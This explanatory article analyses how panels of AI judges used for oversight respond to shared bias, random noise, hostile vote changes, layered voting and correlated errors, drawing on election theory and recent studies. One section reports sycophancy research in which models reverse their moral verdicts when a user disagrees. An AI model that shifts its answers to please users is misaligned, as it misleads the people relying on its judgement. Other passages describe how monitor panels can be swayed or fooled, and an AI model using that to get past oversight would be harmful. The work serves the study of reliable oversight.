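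Adding votes can make a panel more accurate on some items and less accurate on others. Liu gives an example in which a model has a 0.9 probability of answering correctly on 70% of items and a 0.4 probability on the other 30%. One vote per item is right 75% of the time. Accuracy rises to 79% with a majority of five, then declines towards 70% as the number of votes grows. After a few votes, the majority is right on nearly all the easy items, but each further increase in votes makes it more likely to be wrong on the hard ones.

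A test with few votes per item can miss a bias that matters when there are many. Suppose a bias lowers the chance of a correct vote on a group of items from 51% to 49%. With three votes per item, the majority's accuracy drops from 51.5% to 48.5%, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. With 10,001 votes per item, it drops from 98% to 2%.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured what a small panel does to an error that its judges share. The judges checked factual claims, and should have taken neither side when the evidence conflicted. On one dataset, a single judge took a side on 84.0% of the claims with conflicting evidence, and a majority of three did so on 88.7%. The increase is statistically significant but modest. If three independent judges each had an 84% chance of this error on every such claim, their majority would make it 93% of the time. The panel's rate was probably lower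 because its judges tended to err on the same claims. All three took a side on 71% of the claims with conflicting evidence, compared with the 59% expected from independent judges. On another dataset the panel had no detectable effect.

### Do AI verdicts near the threshold move more?

The best evidence for this comes from Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They asked eleven frontier models whether the behaviour in 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. Each model answered 21 times per story, to show how settled its judgement was. They then replayed one of its answers, followed by a user's reply stating the opposite opinion, and compared the result with the same replay without the user's reply.

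In the ten models of the main analysis, the reply changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on stories where the model's own 21 answers had been divided than on stories where they had all agreed. The answers of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 shifted by 92 points on its ten most divided stories, but by only 26 points on average. Those of Opus 5, also from Anthropic, did not shift on either kind of story.

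These models swung unevenly, and their settled answers also shifted. Sonnet 5 moved by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same answer every time. Such stories made up most of the 240 and contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the reply moved most. Part of the reason may be that a model can give 21 identical answers and still have up to a 13% chance of giving the other one. But a disagreeing user is also a strong influence, which can change even answers that are far from the threshold. The density rule applies to small biases, so when the bias is large, an overseer also has to count items further from the threshold.

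Models acting as judges show a similar pattern under pushback. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta challenged the verdicts of nine models on 14 judging tasks. Of the signals available from a single round of votes, the size of the initial jury majority best predicted which verdicts would change.

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one model judge whether six models, including itself, gave harmful responses to 400 harmful requests. The judge used 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One version called the judge an expert in AI safety assessment, while another called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" and differed in other ways too. Switching from the first to the second raised the measured rate of harmful responses from 13% to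 33% for DeepSeek V3 and from 3% to 5% for GPT-4.1.

This is roughly what one would expect if a shared shift affected many borderline responses from one model and few from another. The wording that made the judge stricter here had a consistent effect, since its counterparts in the other instruction styles also gave the highest rates for five of the six models. However, Zhang did not measure support for each response, so we don't know whether the concentration of borderline responses explains the difference between models. The study also can't show which wording was right, because it had no human labels.

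### How noise at a cut-off differs from bias

Noise also changes verdicts near a threshold, but in both directions. The best measurements come from human reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were accepted by both, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

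The conference repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common, so each again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of them. Many disagreements were over papers that one committee had marked as borderline. Counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%.

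The reviewers' scores were noisy but somewhat informative. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 that year and 0.59 in 2021. Arbuzov shows that applying a cut-off to scores with correlations of this size is enough to make about half of the accepted papers differ between the committees.

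The committees accepted different lists of papers, but nearly the same number. Noise pushes some papers above the acceptance threshold and others below it, so the total stays about the same. If both committees shared a bias against some kind of paper, they would agree with each other and reject the same good papers. Cortes and Lawrence warn that "Consistency does not imply correctness", citing the example of two committees that both select papers by the length of their reference lists. Rerunning a panel therefore measures noise, but can't reveal a bias that both runs share.

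Noise and bias both do more damage when items crowd around the threshold. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) studied ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, but the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, which made the papers harder to tell apart. By 2025, six in ten ratings were one of the two marginal scores, just above and just below the acceptance threshold. In simulations fitted to the ratings, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers the first set accepted in 2023, and 54% in 2025.

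For the 2027 conference the figure fell to 47%, mostly because papers had fewer reviews and the rating scale had only four levels. With three reviews on that scale, 21% of the simulated papers had an average rating exactly at the cut-off. Coarse scores can put many items at the threshold even when their underlying quality is spread out. If the cut-off were fixed at that rating, a tiny shift in the average could change the verdict on a fifth of the papers at once. ICLR is less exposed to a uniform shift because it has limited places, and a bias that lowers every score equally doesn't change the ranking.

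### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Unlike an election, an item under oversight often has a right answer that doesn't depend on the votes. When a bias changes a verdict, it may therefore correct it, so the share of verdicts a bias changes may be larger than the share it makes wrong.

For the items with mean support of 0.52, a three-point bias changes 23% of the verdicts, but the effect on accuracy depends on how many of those verdicts were right. If support is well calibrated, "yes" is right for 51% of the items with support of 0.51, and so on. The items that flip from "yes" to "no" are then split almost evenly between those where "yes" was right and those where "no" was right, so the bias corrects nearly as many verdicts as it spoils, and accuracy falls by less than one point. If instead every item is a valid proof that the judges find hard to follow, every flip is an error,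 and accuracy falls from 66% to 42%.

Real judges fall between these extremes. *Jagged Judges* found that on datasets with correct labels, pressure that changed verdicts almost always did more harm than good. Even when accuracy barely changes, a fall in "yes" verdicts from 66% to 42% matters to anyone who uses the pass rate to compare two models or decide whether one is safe enough to release.

A uniform swing also describes many biases poorly, because judges may lean one way on one kind of item and not on another. In Zhang's experiment, the choice of wording moved the rate of harmful verdicts by up to 39.6 points for requests involving copyright, 5.4 points for misinformation and not at all for harassment. Copyright responses may lie closer to the threshold, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm. The wordings may also have changed what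 the judge counted as harm in copyright cases specifically. Yes-or-no verdicts can't distinguish between these explanations.

When biases differ by type, the overall pass rate can hide them. Suppose bias lowers support by three points for half of the items with mean support of 0.52 and raises it by three points for the other half. "Yes" verdicts fall from 66% to 42% among the items that lose support and rise from 66% to 84% among the others. The biases change about a fifth of the verdicts, but the overall pass rate falls only from 66% to 63%.

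## Is majority rule more fragile than other rules, and what do extra layers of voting do?

Whether majority rule is more fragile than other rules depends on the kind of error. When support is at one half, majority rule is more sensitive than any other rule to a bias that moves every judge the same way, and near that point a large panel magnifies even a small bias of this kind. But in large panels, majority rule is among the rules least affected by random errors, and it also holds up well against an opponent who can change only a few votes.

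### Influence and the slope of the curve

A judge's *influence* is the probability that their vote decides the verdict. In *Designing Stable Elections*, Heilman defines it assuming everyone else votes at random, with both options equally likely. In a majority of three, a judge is decisive when the other two split, so each has an influence of one half. If one judge decides alone, that judge has an influence of 1 and the others have 0.

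Many rules fall in between. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs the support of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. If the other fourteen members vote at random, a permanent member is decisive in 848 of the 16,384 possible combinations, and a non-permanent member in 84.

Influence is useful here because it gives the slope of the outcome curve. Suppose each of $n$ judges independently votes "yes" with probability $p$, and let $P(p)$ be the probability of a "yes" verdict. Let $I_i(p)$ be the probability that judge $i$ is decisive at that level of support. For any rule under which an extra "yes" vote never turns a "yes" verdict into a "no", the Margulis–Russo formula is

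$$\frac{dP}{dp}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i(p).$$

As with majority rule in the previous section, a small change in one judge's support affects the outcome only if that judge is decisive, and the effect of a uniform bias is the sum of these individual effects over all $n$ judges. For majority rule at an even split, the sum is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$.

No other rule has a larger sum of influences at $p=\tfrac12$ than majority rule. Bun (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*, shows that a judge's influence equals the probability that their vote agrees with the verdict minus the probability that it disagrees. The sum over all judges is therefore the winning side's average lead in votes. Majority rule makes this lead as large as possible because the larger group always wins. With three judges, the winning side leads by three votes a quarter of the time and by one vote otherwise, so the average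 lead and the slope are both 1.5.

Heilman notes that Rousseau apparently favoured majority rule in 1762 because it makes the outcome agree with as many votes as possible. The same property makes majority rule sensitive to bias, because the outcome closely reflects the votes, including any errors in them.

A single judge is at the other end of the scale, with a slope of 1. Kalai (2018) states in *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* that this is the minimum slope for rules that treat the two options alike. Such a rule can therefore avoid magnifying a uniform bias at an even split, but it can't shrink one.

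Majority is the most sensitive rule only when support is one half. A rule that needs nine "yes" votes out of nine is also fragile around a support of 0.93, where it returns "yes" about half of the time. Its slope there is 4.9, twice the slope of a majority of nine at a support of one half.

### Random errors

Now suppose that votes change at random, independently of one another. Kalai, Itai Benjamini and Oded Schramm studied this kind of error in 1999, a year before the disputed count in Florida made it a public issue. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2005), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved the main result, known as the Majority Is Stablest theorem. It makes these assumptions:

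- Voters choose independently, and each is equally likely to pick either option.
- The rule is *balanced*, which means that each option wins in half of all possible combinations of votes.
- Every voter's influence is small.
- Each vote then changes with the same probability $t$, below one half, independently of the others.

Under these conditions, no rule keeps its outcome more often than majority does, apart from a difference that vanishes as the largest influence shrinks. For a very large majority vote, the probability that the outcome changes is

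$$\frac{\arccos(1-2t)}{\pi}.$$

If 1% of votes change, the outcome changes 6.4% of the time. With 5% of votes changed, it does so 14.4% of the time.

The second and third assumptions exclude rules that are stable for uninteresting reasons. A rule that always returns "yes" never changes its verdict, but it isn't balanced. A rule that follows a single judge changes its verdict only when that judge's vote changes, which happens 1% of the time in the first example, but it gives that judge an influence of 1.

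Weighted votes range from a single judge to an equal vote, and Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that the equal vote is the least stable of them. Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026) report in *When Majority Fails* that the conjecture is false as first stated, and work out almost exactly which noise levels it holds for.

Majority rule can be the rule most sensitive to bias and also the most stable against noise, because random changes mostly cancel. Suppose 10,001 voters each choose "yes" or "no" at random. The winner typically leads by about 100 votes. If 1% of the votes then flip at random, about 100 votes change, but they change in both directions and typically move the lead by only about 20. If a bias of one percentage point instead turns 100 "no" votes into "yes" votes, the lead moves by 200. The random flips change the outcome about 6% of the time, while the bias raises the chance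 of a "yes" outcome from 50% to 98%.

*Majority is Stablest*, a Computational Complexity blog post from 2005, the year of the proof, explains the theorem by comparing majority rule with a majority of majorities, a layered rule in which each group votes and a majority of the groups decides. The table applies both kinds of error to direct and layered votes. The slope measures sensitivity to a uniform bias, and the last column shows how often the verdict changes if each vote has a 5% chance of flipping.

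| Rule | Slope at an even split | Verdicts changed by 5% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.0 | 5.0% |
| 9 judges, direct majority | 2.5 | 10.2% |
| 3 groups of 3 | 2.3 | 10.0% |
| 81 judges, direct majority | 7.2 | 13.9% |
| 9 groups of 9 | 6.1 | 17.9% |
| 59,049 voters, direct majority | 194 | 14.4% |
| 59,049 voters, ten layers of groups of 3 | 58 | 42% |

With 59,049 voters, the direct vote is more than three times as sensitive to a uniform bias as the layered vote, but random errors are about three times as likely to change the layered vote's outcome. *Noise Sensitivity and Chaos in Social Choice Theory* (Kalai, 2005) shows that, for a class of rules that includes natural multi-level majorities, randomly changing even a small fraction of votes produces an outcome that becomes unrelated to the original one as the number of voters grows.

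However, the theorem is of little use for small panels, and most panels of AI judges are closer in size to nine than to 59,049. With nine judges, the layered rule is very slightly more stable than majority, even against random errors. At a 5% error rate, usually at most one of the nine votes changes. The chance that a single random change flips the outcome is proportional to the sum of the judges' influences, and majority maximises that sum. Majority is more stable only when the panel is big enough for many errors to occur and cancel out.

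### Hostile changes

An opponent might instead choose which $k$ votes to change after everyone has voted. Heilman proves that, among balanced rules, majority leaves the fewest combinations of votes in which such an opponent can flip the outcome. The result holds for every odd number of voters, including small panels.

If an opponent can change one of nine judges' votes, they can flip a direct majority in 49% of the possible vote combinations, namely those that split 5–4. If the judges vote in three groups of three and the majority of groups decides, the figure rises to 70%, because the opponent needs only a 2–1 split among the groups and a 2–1 split inside at least one of the two winning groups. If a single judge decides, the opponent can always flip the result. These figures assume that only one vote changes, so they don't apply to a bias that affects every judge.

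### Every symmetric rule becomes steep

Layering makes the curve flatter than a direct vote does, but no number of layers can remove the steepness altogether. This follows from a theorem that Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai proved in 1996, which covers any rule in which every voter plays the same role and an extra "yes" can only help "yes". Kalai and Mossel (2017) restate the theorem in *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory*. For any small probability $\varepsilon$, the range of support over which the chance of "yes" climbs from $\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ has a width of at most $C/\log n$, where $C$ depends only on $\varepsilon$. For two options, no better general bound is possible.

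As the number of voters $n$ grows, the range of support over which the outcome is uncertain narrows much faster under majority rule, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With 59,049 voters, the chance that a direct majority vote returns "yes" rises from 5% to 95% as support goes from 49.7% to 50.3%. With ten layers of majority votes in groups of three, the same rise takes from 48.9% to 51.1%. That range is over three times as wide, but a bias of two percentage points is still enough to turn a probable "yes" into a probable "no".

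A balanced rule can keep the curve gentle in a large panel only if some voter holds a substantial share of the power. Kalai's survey makes this precise using the Shapley value, a measure of power related to influence. The probability that a balanced rule gets the right answer approaches 1 for every competence above one half only if the largest Shapley value shrinks to zero. Here too, the gain in accuracy that Condorcet described comes with sensitivity to bias.

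### When voters influence one another

Majority rule's stability against noise depends on voters choosing independently. Kalai (2018), in *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation*, gives an example in which this stability fails even though the final step is an ordinary majority vote.

Voters live in communities of equal size. Each voter receives a private signal, as random as a coin toss, that favours one of two candidates. Voters normally follow their own signal, but if one candidate has an unusually clear lead in a community, everyone there votes for that candidate. Only a small share of communities vote as blocs in this way, but the difference between the two candidates' bloc votes is much larger than the lead among all other voters.

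The winner's lead in this election is so large that, in a big enough electorate, the result would almost certainly stay the same even if 40% of the votes were miscounted at random. But small random changes to the original signals alter which communities have a clear lead. As the electorate grows, clear leads become rarer and the outcome becomes extremely sensitive to these changes.

An overseer who tests a panel by randomly flipping its recorded votes could find it very stable and still miss errors that affect several judges at once. If the judges respond to one another or to common evidence, the test has to change what they see before they vote.

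### What layers do to accuracy

If nine independent judges are each right with probability 0.55, a direct majority is right 62.1% of the time. If they vote in three groups of three, each group is right 57.5% of the time and the majority of groups is right 61.1% of the time, one percentage point less than the direct majority. If a bias lowered each judge's probability of being right to 0.45, the layered rule would instead be one point more accurate than the direct majority, at 38.9% against 37.9%.

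Böttcher and Kernell prove that this pattern is general. If all voters are equally competent and independent, direct voting is more accurate than layered voting when competence is between one half and one, and less accurate when it is below one half. The gap is largest when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each. For example, if 81 judges are each right 55% of the time, a direct majority is right about 82% of the time. Three groups of 27 are right just over 78% of the time, and nine groups of nine are right just under 78% of the time.

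Layering also lets a minority win. Four votes out of nine are enough if two fall in each of two groups. If nine judges vote at random and split 5–4, the side with four votes wins 21% of the time.

Each further layer shrinks the smallest minority that can win. With groups of three, a side can win with 4 of 9 votes in two layers, 8 of 27 in three, 16 of 81 in four, and 1,024 of 59,049 (1.7%) in ten. For the same number of voters, larger groups require more votes. Böttcher and Kernell calculate that with 81 voters, a side needs at least 41 votes in a direct election, 28 with three groups of 27, and 25 with nine groups of nine. They suggest that gerrymandering, or drawing districts to favour a party, may be easier when the number of districts is close to the number of voters in each.

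These are the best possible arrangements for the minority, and random grouping rarely produces them. They matter if someone can choose the groups, or if similar judges end up together.

### A small bias in every layer

Layers of voting can magnify a slight bias in the voting rule. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, models organisations in which groups of four elect representatives, who form new groups of four to elect the next level, and so on to the top. A 2–2 tie goes to whoever is already in power. This tie-break would almost never matter in a single vote of the whole population.

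In the layered system, a challenger needs three votes in every group of four. If $p$ is the challenger's share at one level, the share at the next is

$$p^4+4p^3(1-p).$$

A challenger who starts with 69% support has 63% of the representatives at the first level, then 53%, 36%, 14%, 1% and finally none. A challenger's share grows from level to level only if it starts above about 77%. In a simulation with 16,384 voters, the challenger lost with 76.07% support and won with 77.05%.

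The same arithmetic would apply to a chain of even-sized AI panels that return "no" on every tie, if the judges in each panel were independent. Odd-sized groups avoid ties, which keeps the tipping point at one half.

### When layers help

The case for direct voting weakens when competence differs between groups. In an example from Böttcher and Kernell, many people abstain in two of three groups, so those two cast three votes each while the third casts five. Voters in the first two groups are right 90% of the time, and those in the third only 10% of the time.

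If all five misled voters vote the wrong way, they need only one mistake from the other six to win a direct vote. The direct majority is right 68% of the time. Under the layered rule, the third group has one vote out of three regardless of turnout, and the outcome is right 95% of the time.

An extra layer of voting can limit the damage from a bias that affects only one cluster of judges. For example, an overseer with five copies of one model and three copies each of two others could give each model a single vote. This would not help against a bias that all three models share, and it could do harm if the largest group were the most reliable.

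### The Electoral College

The best-known layered vote is the US presidential election, in which nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. Heilman reports that, in a simulation with states weighted by the 2010 census, random errors in the votes are more than four times as likely to change the result under this system as under a national majority vote. For 51 states of equal size and a small error rate, the ratio is about 5.7, which is the slope of a 51-member majority. Errors must first change a state's result, and any of the 51 states could then be decisive.

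This calculation assumes that every voter tosses a coin, but a small number of votes can also decide real elections. In 1976, changing 12,791 votes in Ohio and Mississippi would have made the loser president, even though he trailed by 1.7 million votes nationally. In 2000, changing 269 votes in Florida would have reversed the result.

Geruso and Spears (2020), in *How Likely Is It that Courts Will Select the US President*, dropped the coin-toss assumption and simulated 100,000 elections from a model based on state results between 1988 and 2016. Under the Electoral College, disqualifying 2,000 disputed ballots or fewer in one decisive state could reverse the result in 0.90% of the simulations, compared with 0.02% under a national popular vote. For 20,000 ballots, the figures were 6.9% and 0.2%.

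They also show that a layered system isn't always riskier. In a toy example, three states have 1,000 voters each, and one party expects 35%, 53% and 65% of their votes, or 51% nationally. On average, the result is 47 votes from reversal under the layered rule and 73 under a national vote. If the party instead expects 20%, 63% and 70%, its national share is still 51%, but the middle state is now safe. The layered result is then 130 votes from reversal, while the national one is still 73. A layered result depends on the margin in the decisive group, which can't be worked out from the overall vote share.

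### Elections won with fewer votes

In a layered vote, a candidate or party can win with fewer votes than an opponent, which researchers call an *inversion*. Democrats won a majority of New Jersey's congressional seats this way in 1966, and inversions also occurred in parliamentary elections in Britain in 1951 and in New Zealand in 1978 and 1981.

Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2022), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, count four US presidential races in which the winner of the popular vote lost, and argue that these inversions were not flukes. About an eighth of elections have a popular-vote margin of less than one percentage point, and they estimate that about 40% of those will be inversions. In such close elections, the Electoral College is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss at choosing the candidate with more votes. The estimate is stable from 1836 to 2016, despite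 large changes in the states, the parties and who could vote.

### AI oversight designs with layers

Several oversight designs are layered in this way. A developer can have judges vote on separate criteria, such as accuracy and safety, and then combine the results into one verdict. Panels can also pass their verdicts to a higher panel. The proof-labelling procedure in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is layered too. Recursive debate can also settle a claim through verdicts on its parts, as a later section explains.

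Neither the Electoral College's ratio of four nor Galam's threshold of 77% applies to these designs. They use far fewer judges, whose errors may be correlated, and their upper layer often isn't a majority vote.

The rule in the upper layer can matter more than the number of layers. Suppose three judges decide each of three criteria by majority vote, all votes are independent, and a shared bias lowers each judge's chance of voting to pass a criterion from 80% to 77%. If an answer must pass at least two criteria, its chance of passing falls from 97% to 95%. If it must pass all three, the chance falls from 72% to 65%.

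Voting by criterion can also approve something that every judge would reject. Suppose an answer must meet three criteria, and each of three judges thinks it fails a different one. All three would vote "no" on the answer overall, but each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the answer is approved. An overseer can catch such cases by also asking the judges for an overall vote.

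## What happens when AI judges make the same mistakes?

When AI judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, a panel provides less information than its size suggests. Most of the calculations so far assumed independent judges, but experiments with real models have found large overlaps in their errors, and in some experiments a panel did no better than its best member. The overlap also flattens the panel's outcome curve, so a small shared bias remains but changes fewer verdicts than it would with independent judges.

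### The effective number of votes

Each judge scores 1 on every item it gets right and 0 on every item it gets wrong. The correlation $\rho$ between two judges' scores measures how much more often their mistakes coincide than they would by chance. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose a panel has $n$ equally accurate judges, and every pair has the same correlation. If one judge's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the share of judges who are right has variance

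$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For independent judges, the variance is just $\sigma^2/n$. An independent panel that varied as much as the correlated one would therefore have

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

members. This is the *effective number of votes*. The formula comes from survey research, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do.

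As the panel grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ levels off near $1/\rho$. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the example of a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent ones. Nine judges with the same correlation are worth five. At a correlation of 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

### The limit for a very large panel

The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. To get from one to the other, Aksu supposes that the correlation comes from a shared cause $S$, such as a misleading phrase in the item or a gap in the data that all the models learned from. Once $S$ is fixed, the judges are independent, and each is right with probability $p(S)$. In a very large panel, the share of correct votes settles at $p(S)$, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared cause pushes the judges below one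 half:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\text{majority wrong})=P\!\left(p(S)<\tfrac12\right).$$

(This assumes that $p(S)$ never lands exactly on one half.)

Two panels can have the same accuracy per judge and the same correlation but very different limits. In the first section's example, each judge was right with probability 0.75 on 90% of items and 0.25 on the other 10%, which gives an average of 0.70 and a correlation of about 0.11. A second panel whose judges are right with probability 0.85 on half of the items and 0.55 on the other half has the same average and exactly the same correlation.

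The first panel is more accurate with nine judges (86% against 81%), but the second is more accurate with 101 (92% against 90%). As the panels grow further, the first stays at 90% while the second approaches 100%, because each of its judges is more likely than not to be right on every item. Correlation therefore slows the second panel's improvement but permanently limits the first panel's accuracy. An overseer who has measured only the judges' accuracy and correlation can't tell which kind of panel they have.

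### Correlation flattens the outcome curve

In another of Aksu's models, the shared cause varies from item to item along a bell curve. On some items it lowers each judge's chance of being right below one half, so any correlation above zero leaves an error rate that adding judges can't remove. The table applies this model to a very large panel. The third column gives the majority's accuracy when each judge is right 70% of the time, and the last column gives the slope of the outcome curve when support is evenly split.

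| Correlation between judges | Effective votes, at most | Accuracy of the majority | Slope at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 71% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 1.0 |

As the judges' errors become more correlated, both the accuracy and the slope fall. Judges who always vote the same way act like a single judge, so they don't correct one another's mistakes or magnify a small change in support. At a correlation of 0.4, a shared bias of three percentage points changes about 4% of verdicts near an even split. If the judges were independent, the same bias would change about 7% of these verdicts with nine judges and 24% with 101.

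However, the change never drops below 3% in this model, no matter how strong the correlation is, because the bias lowers average support by three points and voting does not correct it. A highly correlated panel is therefore safer than a large independent one only in the sense that a single judge is, and it costs more to run than a single judge.

A shared bias can also leave the correlation between judges' errors unchanged. If a change in the instructions makes every judge slightly less accurate on every item, their mistakes become more common but not necessarily more correlated. To find such a bias, an overseer has to check the direction of the errors as well as their correlation.

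### Nine judges from seven model families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this overlap in the most detail. Its panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On the main dataset, MNLI, each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI the judges chose the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two chatbot answers. Each test used 1,000 items.

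| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Predicted if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The average correlation between two judges on MNLI was 0.39. By the formula, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The first five judges supplied 90% of what all nine did. Removing one judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

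The predictions for independent judges already allow for some items being harder than others. They use a separate accuracy for each judge in each of three groups of items, sorted by how much the human annotators disagreed. This adjustment explained only 7% of the 22-point gap on MNLI. Using ten groups instead of three raised that to 13.5%. But human disagreement is only a rough guide to which items are hard for a model, so a better measure of difficulty might explain more.

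Unanimous answers were wrong much more often than they would have been if the judges had voted independently. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent votes. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the items where any judge disagreed.

The judges were also unanimous far more often than independent judges would be. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, 67.5%, would all be right on about 3% of items. The real judges were all right on 29% and all wrong on 5%. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) call this shortage of split votes a "dissent deficit". They point out that even excellent independent judges disagree regularly. If 20 such judges are each right 90% of the time,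 at least two will be on each side in 61% of cases, although the majority will almost never be wrong. A panel may also seldom split because its questions are easy, so a deficit is evidence of shared errors only after adjusting for difficulty.

Using models from different companies did little to make the judges' errors more independent. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine judges. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and sampling more randomly made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the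 overlap in their errors.

These results cover models from 2025 or earlier, and the errors of newer models may overlap more or less. The language datasets also deliberately include many items that people disagree about, so some "errors" may be defensible readings of the sentence. But that can't explain all of the overlap, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It had the fewest on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a human majority. Ten labels sampled from the human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, though the humans had an advantage because their own majority defined the right answer.

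### Predicting how far a jury will fall short

If correlation between judges' errors explains why panels are less accurate than expected, a formula that includes it should predict their accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on juries made of repeated samples from one model. The judges chose the better of two answers in the LLMBar and PandaLM datasets.

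Their formula lets the chance of a correct vote, $q$, vary from item to item. It follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

$$q\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(ps,\,(1-p)s\bigr),\qquad s=\frac1\rho-1,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote. When $\rho$ is small, $q$ stays close to $p$ on every item. When $\rho$ is near 1, $q$ is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the model either gets an item right every time or wrong every time. The jury's predicted accuracy is the chance that a majority is right, averaged over all values of $q$.

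Predictions that assumed the judges were independent typically missed the jury's real accuracy by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Predictions that included the correlation between judges typically missed by 0.8 and 0.4 points, and the largest miss was under two. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes whose majority they were predicting, so their results show that the formula describes these juries well, but not yet that it can predict the accuracy of a new one.

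On LLMBar, the correlations between separate samples from one model ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Separate samples can't influence one another, so all of this correlation comes from differences between items. A Qwen3 model gave nearly the same answer each time it judged the same item.

When a model is usually wrong, correlation between its votes can keep a majority vote from being even less accurate. A single vote from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time. Because that is below one half, a majority of five independent votes should have been right only 43% of the time. Instead, accuracy rose slightly, to 48.2%, because the votes were too similar for majority voting to magnify the model's weakness much.

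The same formula fits the panel of nine different models, although Yang and colleagues did not apply it there. With an average accuracy of 67.5% and a correlation of 0.39, it gives a majority accuracy of 71%, with all nine judges right on 29% of items and all nine wrong on 4.7%. The actual figures were 72.0%, 29.0% and 5.1%. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes two possible answers and MNLI has three. Even so, average accuracy and correlation, which an overseer can measure on a labelled sample, explain most of the panel's results.

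### Repeated votes on criteria that a model gets wrong

An average correlation does not show which items are harmed by more votes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such items in a common form of oversight, where a judge checks a long piece of AI work against one written criterion at a time. Human annotators had already decided whether the work met each criterion. In one experiment, six models voted nine times on each criterion in a fifth of the benchmark, including roughly 170 criteria for coding work.

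One of the models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, was wrong in most of its nine votes on 19.8% of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, and a majority of nine 0.0%. On the other 80.2%, accuracy rose towards 100% with more votes.

The 0.0% is true by definition. Peng and colleagues put a criterion in this group if fewer than half of its nine votes were right, so the majority was always wrong. The figures illustrate Condorcet's theorem in reverse but do not test it. A fair test would use one set of votes to find the criteria on which most votes are wrong and a second set to measure the majority's accuracy on them.

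The model's overall score, which averages its accuracy on the criteria that the work met and its accuracy on those it did not, is better evidence. For coding, the score rose 0.6 points with three votes, then fell, and with nine votes it was 3.6 points lower than with one. The other five models all gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points with nine votes. This rise and fall would be expected from a model that tends to be right on most criteria but is right slightly less than half the time on some others. But the sample contained only about 29 criteria that the work failed to meet, spread over four categories, and these count as much in the score as all the rest, so a few changed verdicts could have caused the drop.

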